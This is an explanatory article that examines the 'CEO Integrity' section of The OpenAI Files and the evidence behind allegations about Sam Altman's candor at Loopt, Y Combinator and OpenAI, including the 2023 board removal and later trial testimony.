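# The "CEO integrity" section of The OpenAI Files: public accounts of Sam Altman's candor and conduct

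## What is the "CEO integrity" section, and what does it claim?

The OpenAI Files is an online archive about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released it on 18 June 2025. Its "CEO Integrity" section collects press reports, documents and statements by former colleagues that cast doubt on the honesty and leadership of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

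Altman started Loopt, a location-sharing company, as a student and later ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young technology companies. In 2015 he, Elon Musk and several engineers and researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman became its chief executive in 2019.

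### A company under a nonprofit board

Building such systems cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Its founders capped investors' returns at no more than 100 times the money they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. They also left the nonprofit's directors in control of the subsidiary. The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors, and could dismiss the chief executive.

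In autumn 2023 this nonprofit board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Fortune (2023) listed the other four as Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Those four removed Altman that November, but he returned within a week.

A board like this depends heavily on what its chief executive tells it. Directors of an ordinary company can watch the share price, and large shareholders will complain to them if something looks wrong, but a share price doesn't measure whether a company "benefits all of humanity". The outside directors had other jobs and learned much of what they knew about safety reviews and product launches from management. If the chief executive misinformed them, their formal power over him was of little practical use.

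The archive's makers start instead from what is at stake. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes at length a passage in which they write that OpenAI believes humanity may be only a handful of years from technologies that could automate most human labor. They conclude that the companies leading that race must meet "exceptionally high standards" in both their governance and the integrity of their leaders. This seems right as a standard for conduct, and it has the merit of relying on OpenAI's own account of what it is building. But an allegation against Altman still needs as much evidence as the same allegation against the head of a company with less at stake.

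### The archive and its makers

Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of the Midas Project, collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month of that time on The OpenAI Files, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The site runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. Its makers say it draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. They sort their concerns into four areas: the company's restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. These areas overlap. For example, Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI are listed under conflicts of interest but also bear on his candor.

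Much of the material in *The OpenAI Files* (2025) was previously published. A typical entry on its homepage has a quotation, the speaker's name and former job, a date and a link to the original. The remarks there by Sutskever and by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, come from an article published in The Atlantic a month earlier. Elsewhere, Johnston and his colleagues put OpenAI's 2019 declaration that it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission next to its December 2024 announcement that it would become a corporation that balances the public benefit against the interests of shareholders.

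As Nolan noted, news outlets had already published much of this over the years. An entry in the archive is therefore about as reliable as the report it links to, and readers need to consult that report to judge it. The 200 sources may not all be independent, because several articles can go back to the same few people. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that the sources also included confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company, which outsiders cannot check.

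The two publishers describe their joint work differently. Johnston told The Verge that it was "an archival project" that gives readers information so they can draw their own conclusions. Sacha Haworth, who heads the Tech Oversight Project, stated her own conclusions in the group's launch press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). She said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and accused him of self-dealing and of being unwilling to spend money on making products safe.

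Johnston's description is more useful to a reader, but it is a little too modest. The homepage text calls the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth", which is more argumentative than an archive's language usually is. Haworth's word "lied" implies that Altman knew his statement was false, and evidence of that is much harder to find than evidence that the statement was wrong. A person can also tell a board something false through carelessness, bad memory or a misunderstanding with a lawyer.

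OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. The publishers stated on the site that they had taken no funding, editorial direction or help from Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival and sued Altman and the company.

OpenAI's lawyers later tested that statement. On 19 August 2025, Field reported, a process server knocked on Johnston's door, and two 15-page subpoenas followed by email, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. As part of its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI asked for every source of the group's funding, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk, but suggested that Musk was unlikely to be funding the Midas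 Project, which had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against Musk and that groups opposing its restructuring could in theory have his backing. OpenAI also maintains that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign against it. That may justify asking who funds a critic, but it is a weak reason to request everything the critic has written about the company's structure. Some people inside OpenAI were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, but publicly objected to the tactic.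 A judge in the case said in August that the court was reconsidering its permission for this line of inquiry after seeing how much OpenAI had requested.

As of October 2025, Johnston had avoided handing over the full set of documents, though insurers had since refused to cover the Midas Project. The Tech Oversight Project had reported no subpoena by then. Kwon's explanation rested on a suspicion and does not show that Musk paid for the archive. Even if he had, the accuracy of the claims about Altman would depend on the original reports, most of which predate the archive.

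### The three findings

The section on Altman has three main findings, which Filonov summarized in a digest for the business site Oninvest. The digest is also titled *The OpenAI Files*.

People tried to remove Altman at each of the three organizations he has led. Senior staff at Loopt went to the board about him twice. The OpenAI Files contends that he had to leave Y Combinator, and OpenAI's directors dismissed him.

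The second finding is about the contracts OpenAI had departing employees sign. Altman said he had not known of their harshest terms, but his signature is on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to enforce those terms.

The last claim is that Altman gave OpenAI's directors false information more than once. He allegedly told them, falsely, that lawyers had approved an exception to a safety procedure and, on another occasion, that one director wanted a colleague off the board.

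These are different kinds of claims. Colleagues tried to remove Altman, but what that shows about him depends on their reasons and on how well they knew his conduct. The claims about what he told the directors concern particular conversations, and the evidence is memory, notes and, since 2025, sworn testimony. The finding about the exit agreements is the easiest to follow from start to finish because it is based on documents and a public statement by Altman. It is also a good example of how the archive works.

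### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that an employee earns over several years. Once earned, equity is "vested", and in most companies the employee keeps it for good. At OpenAI, vested equity could be worth millions of dollars, and for many people it was most of what they owned.

The OpenAI Files quotes the terms of the exit agreement from an article by Kelsey Piper, which Vox published in May 2024, the week that Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a safety team, resigned. The agreement, which Piper had seen, forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Departing employees therefore had to promise silence to keep what they had already earned, whereas severance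 deals commonly offer extra money for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had declined to sign and expected to forfeit equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

The secrecy clause also helps explain why the terms stayed out of the news for so long, because a former employee would have broken the agreement by complaining about it.

Altman responded on X on 18 May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He said he had not known about it but should have. He took the blame, said the company had been correcting its standard paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

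Four days later Piper published a second article, based on leaked company documents. They included incorporation papers that Altman had signed on 10 April 2023 for the holding company that manages employees' equity. Several passages in those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel a former employee's equity or stop that person from selling it. Other executives, including Kwon, who would later defend the subpoenas, had signed the papers that went to departing staff.

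OpenAI then changed its terms. In messages that same week, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the bans they had already accepted, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. In a policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2024) told its staff that they should feel free to report problems without fear of reprisal, but that policy covers reporting misconduct, not criticizing a former employer in public.

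Altman's signature shows that he authorized the documents. He would generally be legally bound by them even if he hadn't read them, and a chief executive cannot disown a power he personally gave his company. But the signature doesn't show that he had read the passages on cancellation, or that he remembered them a year later. Executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, often relying on a short summary. The documents Altman signed created a power over equity, but the threat to use it against people who would not keep quiet appeared in the exit papers, which other people signed, so he could have known about the power without knowing about the threat.

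Piper's articles didn't include evidence that would fill that gap, such as an email explaining the clause to Altman or a lawyer's account of a meeting about it. If Altman knew about the clause, his public denial was false. If he didn't, he put his employees' savings at risk without finding out what he was signing, and left the threat in place until a journalist wrote about it. Only the first would be dishonest, and the documents don't show which happened. The evidence supports little more than the cautious wording that documents suggest he had approved the terms.

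When Achiam objected to the subpoenas in October 2025, he referred to the crisis over confidentiality agreements and warned against losing the public's trust again.

### What the archive's makers ask for

Johnston and his co-publishers group their proposals under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. On leadership, they want the people who guide this work to meet an unusually high standard and to be carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest. According to Filonov, they also call for more accountability from managers and a new investigation of Altman.

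The law firm WilmerHale had already investigated Altman's removal for the board, finishing in March 2024. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune (2024), which cited OpenAI's published summary. The summary did not explain why the directors had lost trust in him. A second inquiry with access to emails and drafts could establish facts that a collection of press clippings cannot, such as what Altman knew about the exit agreements.

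It is less clear who would order one. Filonov doubted that anyone would force OpenAI to act on the proposals, and the nonprofit, which has the most obvious authority, has since moved closer to the company. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, shares all but one of its directors with the business it oversees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the restructuring, warned of signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as independently as the agreements intended. Congress has applied some pressure instead. In May 2026 Comer (2026), the chairman of the House oversight committee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing and documents about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers.

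## What happened at Loopt and Y Combinator?

The OpenAI Files counts three attempts to remove Altman, two of which came before OpenAI's board dismissed him. At Loopt, employees complained, but the board kept him. He did leave Y Combinator, and the people involved still disagree about why.

### Loopt

Altman founded Loopt in 2005, at 19, and ran it as chief executive until its sale. The company made a mobile phone app that showed people where their friends were. Before the iPhone, mobile carriers controlled phones' location data, so a company like Loopt had to win over carriers before it could reach users. Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024) describes Altman seeking a meeting in 2005 with Boost Mobile's head of business development, who had no idea who he was. According to NDTV, the app eventually had five million registered users and partnerships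 with major American carriers.

In December 2023, a month after the events at OpenAI, The Wall Street Journal reported that a group of senior Loopt employees had twice urged the board to fire Altman over "deceptive and chaotic" behavior. The phrase has been widely repeated since, but it was the Journal's summary of the employees' complaints, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The complaints are more than a decade old, and nobody has put their name to them.

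The board turned the employees down both times. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had invested in Loopt, supported Altman. He stayed until Green Dot, a prepaid card company, bought the business in 2012 for about $43 million. Loopt never fired him, so accounts that say every company he led forced him out are wrong about Loopt.

Sequoia's support is some evidence in Altman's favor, since its partners knew the company and could hear both sides. But Sequoia also had other reasons to keep him happy. The Journal reported that while running Loopt, Altman scouted investments for Sequoia and helped it invest in Stripe, the payments company, which became one of the most lucrative startup investments of the period. Sequoia then helped arrange Loopt's sale to Green Dot, another company it had backed.

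Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, retold the story in *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman published in May 2025. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz took it up in their investigation of Altman for The New Yorker in April 2026. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks*, they credited Hagey for the claim that senior employees, worried about Altman's leadership and "lack of transparency", went to the board twice. Gizmodo then attributed the claim to the magazine's investigation without naming Hagey. Most of the reporting on the two approaches to the board leads back to one newsroom, though a reader who has seen the story in all these places may think several reporters have confirmed it.

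The story is probably true in outline, because a reporter writing a full biography had every chance to find out if it was wrong. But the press accounts don't name the people who complained or quote any letter or board minutes. The Journal wrote that Altman pursued side projects while Loopt struggled, which helps explain "chaotic" but does little to explain "deceptive". Without knowing what he said and to whom, outsiders can't tell whether the employees had caught him in lies or had lost patience with a very young boss.

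One senior colleague, Mark Jacobstein, spoke under his own name. Jacobstein, who was Loopt's chief operating officer, told the Journal that if Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". He called this an extraordinary trait for entrepreneurs with very ambitious plans, but allowed that it may lead a person to stretch and can make others uncomfortable. This is only a partial defense. Founders have to describe products that don't exist yet, and experienced investors discount what they hear. Employees and directors can't do that as easily, because they need the information to do their jobs. Still, if Jacobstein is right, Altman believed some of the things that his colleagues took for lies.

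According to Inc.'s summary of the New Yorker article, former employees generally liked Altman and were loyal to him despite his tendency to exaggerate, and one vocal board member supported him.

### Y Combinator

Y Combinator is a startup accelerator. It accepts young companies in batches, gives each a small investment and a few months of advice in return for a stake of several percent, and introduces them to investors. Paul Graham, his wife Jessica Livingston and two others founded it in 2005, and Loopt was in the first batch. Graham admired Altman from early on. In a 2008 essay about fundraising, quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that you could parachute Altman onto an island of cannibals and find him king five years later. In 2014 he picked Altman, then 28, to run Y Combinator.

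Altman was president of Y Combinator for five years, and for most of that time he was also building OpenAI. When he left in 2019, he appeared simply to be moving to OpenAI full-time. But in November 2023, The Washington Post reported that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to dismiss him. The Post cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*. One insider described Altman's approach as a "school of loose management" that was all about "what's in it for me".

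The Post's sources complained that Altman was often absent, which annoyed his peers and some of the startups he was supposed to be helping. They also objected to his personal investments in companies he had found through Y Combinator. The Post treated this concern as separate from the reasons for his departure and noted that others at Y Combinator had made such investments too. A month later, the Journal reported that Altman had barred other partners from running outside funds while keeping his own.

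The complaint about absence is easy to believe, since nobody disputes that Altman was running two organizations. The complaint about investments is harder to assess. An investor told The New Yorker that Altman had a reputation for putting his own money into the most promising companies and "blocking outside investors". Inc. reported that Altman denies blocking anyone. The investor was describing a reputation, and to assess the claim further we would need a founder willing to say that Altman had told them to turn an investor away.

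**The chairman announcement.** This is the best-documented part of the story. According to the Journal, Altman proposed to smooth his exit by moving from president to chairman, and announced the change on the firm's website. The partners had never agreed to it. Farrow and Marantz traced how the wording changed, in a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He Is Alive* (2026). A May 2019 post about Y Combinator's new president carried the note "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC". A few months later the note read that he had "stepped away from any formal position at YC", and after that it disappeared. A filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he wasn't aware of this until much later.

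The edits show that Y Combinator's website announced an appointment that did not go through, but not what Altman had been told. He may have known that the partners were against it, or he may have had an encouraging conversation with one of the founders and assumed the rest would agree. The Journal again relied on unnamed sources for the claim that the partners never agreed. Even if Altman expected their approval, it was careless of a president to announce his own next title before he had it.

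**Graham's version.** Graham has objected to the word "fired" since 2023. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he told the Journal, adding that even this would be wrong because Altman had agreed immediately. He gave a fuller account on X in May 2024, after Toner had used the episode to help explain the OpenAI board's decision. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work there full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else, and Altman agreed. Graham said the founders would have been just as happy if Altman had found a new chief executive for OpenAI and stayed at Y Combinator: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

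Altman's own account is similar. He has maintained in public and in recent depositions (sworn testimony taken outside court) that Y Combinator never fired him, and he told The New Yorker that he did not resist leaving.

Y Combinator announced Altman's change of role on 8 March 2019, three days before OpenAI announced the subsidiary. This order only slightly weakens Graham's account, because Livingston could easily have known about the plan before the public did.

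**The New Yorker's version.** Farrow and Marantz start the story earlier and give a different reason for Altman's departure. By 2018, they write, several partners were frustrated enough with Altman's behavior to complain to Graham. He and Livingston apparently had a frank conversation with Altman, and Graham then began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. They report that Graham has been "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and that Graham has told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". They base this on discussions with several Y Combinator founders and partners and on materials from the time.

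Graham replied within days. He denied that he and Livingston had removed Altman because partners distrusted him, and said he kept repeating this only because false accounts of his own actions annoyed him. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a partner told him that he and some others had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had assured the founders nobody was unhappy, so Altman was either out of touch or lying to them. He added that every president of Y Combinator tends to say nobody is unhappy, and that Altman's successor had been wrong about it too. The founders have since learned to ask the partners themselves.

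Much of the conflicting accounts can be true at once. Graham concedes that some partners were unhappy. The founders could have heard their complaints, grown tired of sharing their president with OpenAI, and told him to pick one. By early 2019, his choice must have been easy to guess. Graham also told The New Yorker that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". That sounds more like a push than a neutral question, although they may have been pushing him only to choose.

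The accounts still conflict over motive and over whether Altman resisted. Graham says publicly that the problem was Altman holding two jobs, but the magazine reports that he privately cites mistrust. He told the Journal that Altman agreed at once, but the magazine reports that he said at the time that Altman was resisting. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #16* that Graham's denial does not contradict what the article reported. This seems right about the sequence of events but wrong about the motive, which Graham flatly denies. Either Graham has told different stories in public and in private, or people who heard him read more into his words than he meant. The materials that Farrow and Marantz saw might settle the question.

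Graham and the magazine agree that he used the word "lying." He says it was one of two explanations for a single false statement about whether the partners were happy, while the magazine presents it as a judgment of Altman's conduct in general. There may also have been more than one conversation.

Graham, Livingston and Altman know first-hand how the departure came about. Most of the partners whose complaints started it are anonymous, and they know their own grievances better than they know what the founders said to Altman. Livingston's account would be the most useful, since Graham says she was the one who told Altman to choose, but these reports describe her part mainly through Graham, her husband.

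Graham has a financial interest as well. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, heard from an unnamed source that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Gruber thinks journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should disclose this. He is right, though Graham's share of the stake is not public. Gruber had also noticed that Graham keeps denying he removed Altman but never says that Altman is honest. That silence is weak evidence against Altman, but it also counts a little against the idea that Graham is protecting his investment, since he could have done that by vouching for Altman.

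The same stake led Musk's lawyer to question Altman's candor. At the trial of Musk v. Altman in May 2026, Altman admitted to an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, Tech Brew reported. The lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in the company. Altman's lawyers later accused their opponent of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

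### The same traits, seen by supporters

Y Combinator grew quickly under Altman, and he kept powerful friends through all of this. Livingston was among OpenAI's first donors in 2015, and Y Combinator's research arm helped start it. Such support is evidence that he was good at the work, but it is weaker evidence of his honesty, because some of his supporters did not know what had happened. The Journal found that even Peter Thiel, the first backer of Altman's investment fund, did not know for years about the circumstances of Altman's departure from Y Combinator.

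Altman explains much of the criticism by saying that he has tended, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". This fits parts of the Y Combinator story fairly well. Someone who hates confrontation might tell the founders that all the partners are happy, or announce a chairmanship to avoid admitting that he is on his way out. His directors would also be unable to rely on him for bad news, which is a serious fault whether or not he means to deceive them.

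The harshest judgment from these years came from Aaron Swartz, a programmer who was in the first Y Combinator batch with Altman. In their New Yorker profile, Farrow and Marantz report that Swartz warned a friend, not long before he died in 2013, that Altman "can never be trusted". Gruber, who knew Swartz fairly well, gives this significant weight. But the warning became public through friends, long after Swartz's death, and the quote includes no specific incident that anyone could check. When Musk's lawyer tried to raise the profile during Altman's cross-examination, the judge quickly stopped the lawyer.

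## Why did OpenAI's board remove Altman, and how did he return?

The four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 publicly accused him of a lack of candor but gave no example. He was back within five days. Most of their explanation came in May 2024 or at the trial two years later.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members after three directors left earlier in 2023. The bylaws let a majority remove a director in writing, without a meeting or a warning, so four votes were enough. On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

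Altman found out the next day, a Friday, on a video call he took in a Las Vegas hotel room. The directors published their announcement right after he hung up, he wrote in an essay quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #10*. The announcement said that after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors in their duties, and that they no longer had confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman as chairman. He was supposed to stay on as an employee but quit the same day. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

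Over the weekend the two sides discussed his return. On one call the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. According to extracts from The New Yorker published by Slashdot, people on the call said he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't recall the exchange. One director took the remark to mean that he would keep lying, but he may only have been exasperated.

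On Sunday the board stood by its decision in a second statement, blaming Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". It then replaced Murati, who by now wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages that night. In them, Field reported, Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps", but also wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had turned down a board arrangement that D'Angelo was trying to broker.

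Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too.

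The remaining directors gave in on 21 November and let Altman return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back at first. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. OpenAI told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

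Altman testified at the trial that he had been prepared to "run back into the burning building" to rescue the company, on certain conditions. One was that the old board be replaced by a new one that "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Microsoft had sought clarity from the board while making contingency plans to hire OpenAI's people (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). That may well be accurate, but Microsoft had little need to demand anything once it had offered jobs to the entire staff.

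### What the silence cost the directors

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make engineers stay. They needed employees and Microsoft to accept the decision, and neither had anything to judge it by. Staff knew Altman but could not examine the accusation against him. They also had money at stake, because the upheaval threatened a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their letter complained about the "process" by which the board had acted. Few of the signatories can have known what Altman had told the directors, so the letter is poor evidence about that, though it is good evidence that they wanted the company to survive.

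Toner explained in 2024 that the directors had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That explains why his removal on Friday came as a surprise, but not why the directors stayed silent on Saturday, when he already knew. Their lawyers reportedly advised them to say little, and details would also have exposed Sutskever and Murati, whose complaints had been a large part of the case against Altman. The directors were able to explain themselves in private, since Murati texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and faulted her for not telling her own team about her part in the decision.

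It is hard to know whether an explanation would have saved the board. Citing two or three concrete incidents might at least have split the staff, and would have given Microsoft a reason to wait. Altman has called the outcome a governance failure. He said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer played the clip to the jury, and that Altman then clarified that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

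### What the directors say he left out

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and wrote that Altman's behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. Later that week, Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and "in some cases" lied outright (Fortune, 2024).

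Their article also mentioned "a toxic culture of lying", which they attributed to senior leaders at OpenAI. The phrase appeared again in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026), which covered McCauley's recorded testimony at the trial. McCauley said that the board was hearing of a culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Here she was largely passing on what executives had told her, but she spoke for herself when she said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

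Neither woman says a single act led to the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said a starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own worries. A pattern can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but it is only as strong as the incidents in it. In three of the known incidents, the complaint is that Altman failed to tell the board something.

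The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about it. Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers also represented her, but her testimony agrees with Toner's.

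Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. The usual defense is that nobody expected the launch to matter. OpenAI regarded it internally as a "low-key research preview", and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. This is a fair answer to the charge that he hid something momentous, but a weaker answer to Toner's broader conclusion that he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". A chief executive who wanted to keep directors informed would tell them about small launches too.

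The OpenAI Startup Fund is a more serious matter. It invested in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said he never told the board this, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. In Hagey's account, a director heard about the fund by chance at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the board then spent months finding out who owned it. OpenAI says that using Altman's name was the quickest way to set the fund up, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he earned nothing from it. He gave up control in 2024.

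If OpenAI's account of the money is right, Altman did not profit from the fund, but he still should have told the board that he controlled it. Whoever controls a fund can decide which companies get its money, and the other directors can't judge a possible conflict of interest if they don't know about it. His statements about having no financial interest may have been literally true but still misleading.

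The third omission was a test of GPT-4 in India. In late 2022, before the model was public, Microsoft tested it on users there without approval from OpenAI and Microsoft's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed the risks of models before release. Hagey writes that the directors learned of this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up. Microsoft at first disputed that it had skipped the review but later acknowledged it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

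Microsoft ran the test, so Altman's responsibility depends on when he heard about it. If he knew before that meeting, his silence is difficult to excuse, because six hours was enough time to mention that a partner had bypassed the company's main safety check.

### What they say he told them falsely

Toner also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Hagey describes one such occasion in the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that the deployment safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

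Outsiders could settle this allegation more easily than any of the others, because there should be a record of what the safety body approved. If Hagey's account is right, what Altman said was false, though he may not have known it. Toner testified that the safety body's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that they were fairly slapdash at first, and a busy chief executive could easily have believed that something had been approved when it had not. Still, he was assuring the directors about exactly what they were there to oversee, and he evidently had not checked.

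A similar claim concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. McCauley testified that Altman wrongly said the legal department had told him the model needed no safety review. Press accounts conflict. A report carried by Sarkariforms connects the supposed legal clearance with a launch in India, TechCrunch writes of GPT-4 in India, and Hagey treats the two as separate incidents about a year apart. Hagey's version is more plausible because the Indian test took place before GPT-4 was public, when GPT-4 Turbo did not yet exist. She also writes that Altman made the remark to Murati, who checked with OpenAI's top lawyer and learned that the lawyer had not said this.

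David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, told the jury that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts. If so, he seems right, because directors who tolerate false reports that cause no harm will soon be unable to get accurate information.

The last allegation is about Toner. In October 2023 Toner, who works at a Georgetown University research center, and two colleagues published a paper on how companies and governments can signal that they take AI risks seriously. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, a rival. Altman complained to her that it had harmed the company. Toner says he then "started lying to other board members" to get her removed. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner obviously had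 to leave the board, but McCauley had not said that.

A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker in December 2023 that Altman admitted to having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed but denied manipulating the board. This defense is weaker than it would be for the safety approvals, because Altman had no complicated process to misremember here, only a recent conversation with one person about another. McCauley knows what she said and Sutskever knows what he heard, so if there was a misunderstanding, Altman must have mistaken a vague or polite remark of McCauley's for agreement. People do make that mistake, especially when they badly want someone to agree.

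Toner has said that by late October the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman. She has called the paper overplayed, though some accounts treat it as the cause of the dismissal, as if she had removed Altman before he could remove her. If she is right about the timing, the quarrel over the paper did not start the case against him, though by then the directors were also not inclined to give him the benefit of the doubt.

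### Altman's answer

Altman rejects the central charge. He testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to Luciano-Adams. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming.

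Altman has been more self-critical outside court. In the essay about his dismissal, he called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". In April 2026, after the New Yorker investigation, he wrote in a blog post that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which he said had "led to a huge mess for the company". These admissions are about how he dealt with the conflict. He has not publicly conceded that any particular thing he told the directors was untrue.

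Toner answered this defense in 2024, two years before Altman used it in court. She said he could always give an innocuous explanation for any single case, but after years of this all four directors found that they could not believe him. Her argument has force, because half a dozen misunderstandings that all leave the board knowing less than it should are harder to attribute to chance than one. But people who already distrust someone also interpret ambiguous incidents in the worst light, and the directors never put their list to Altman before they dismissed him, so they didn't hear any good answers he had.

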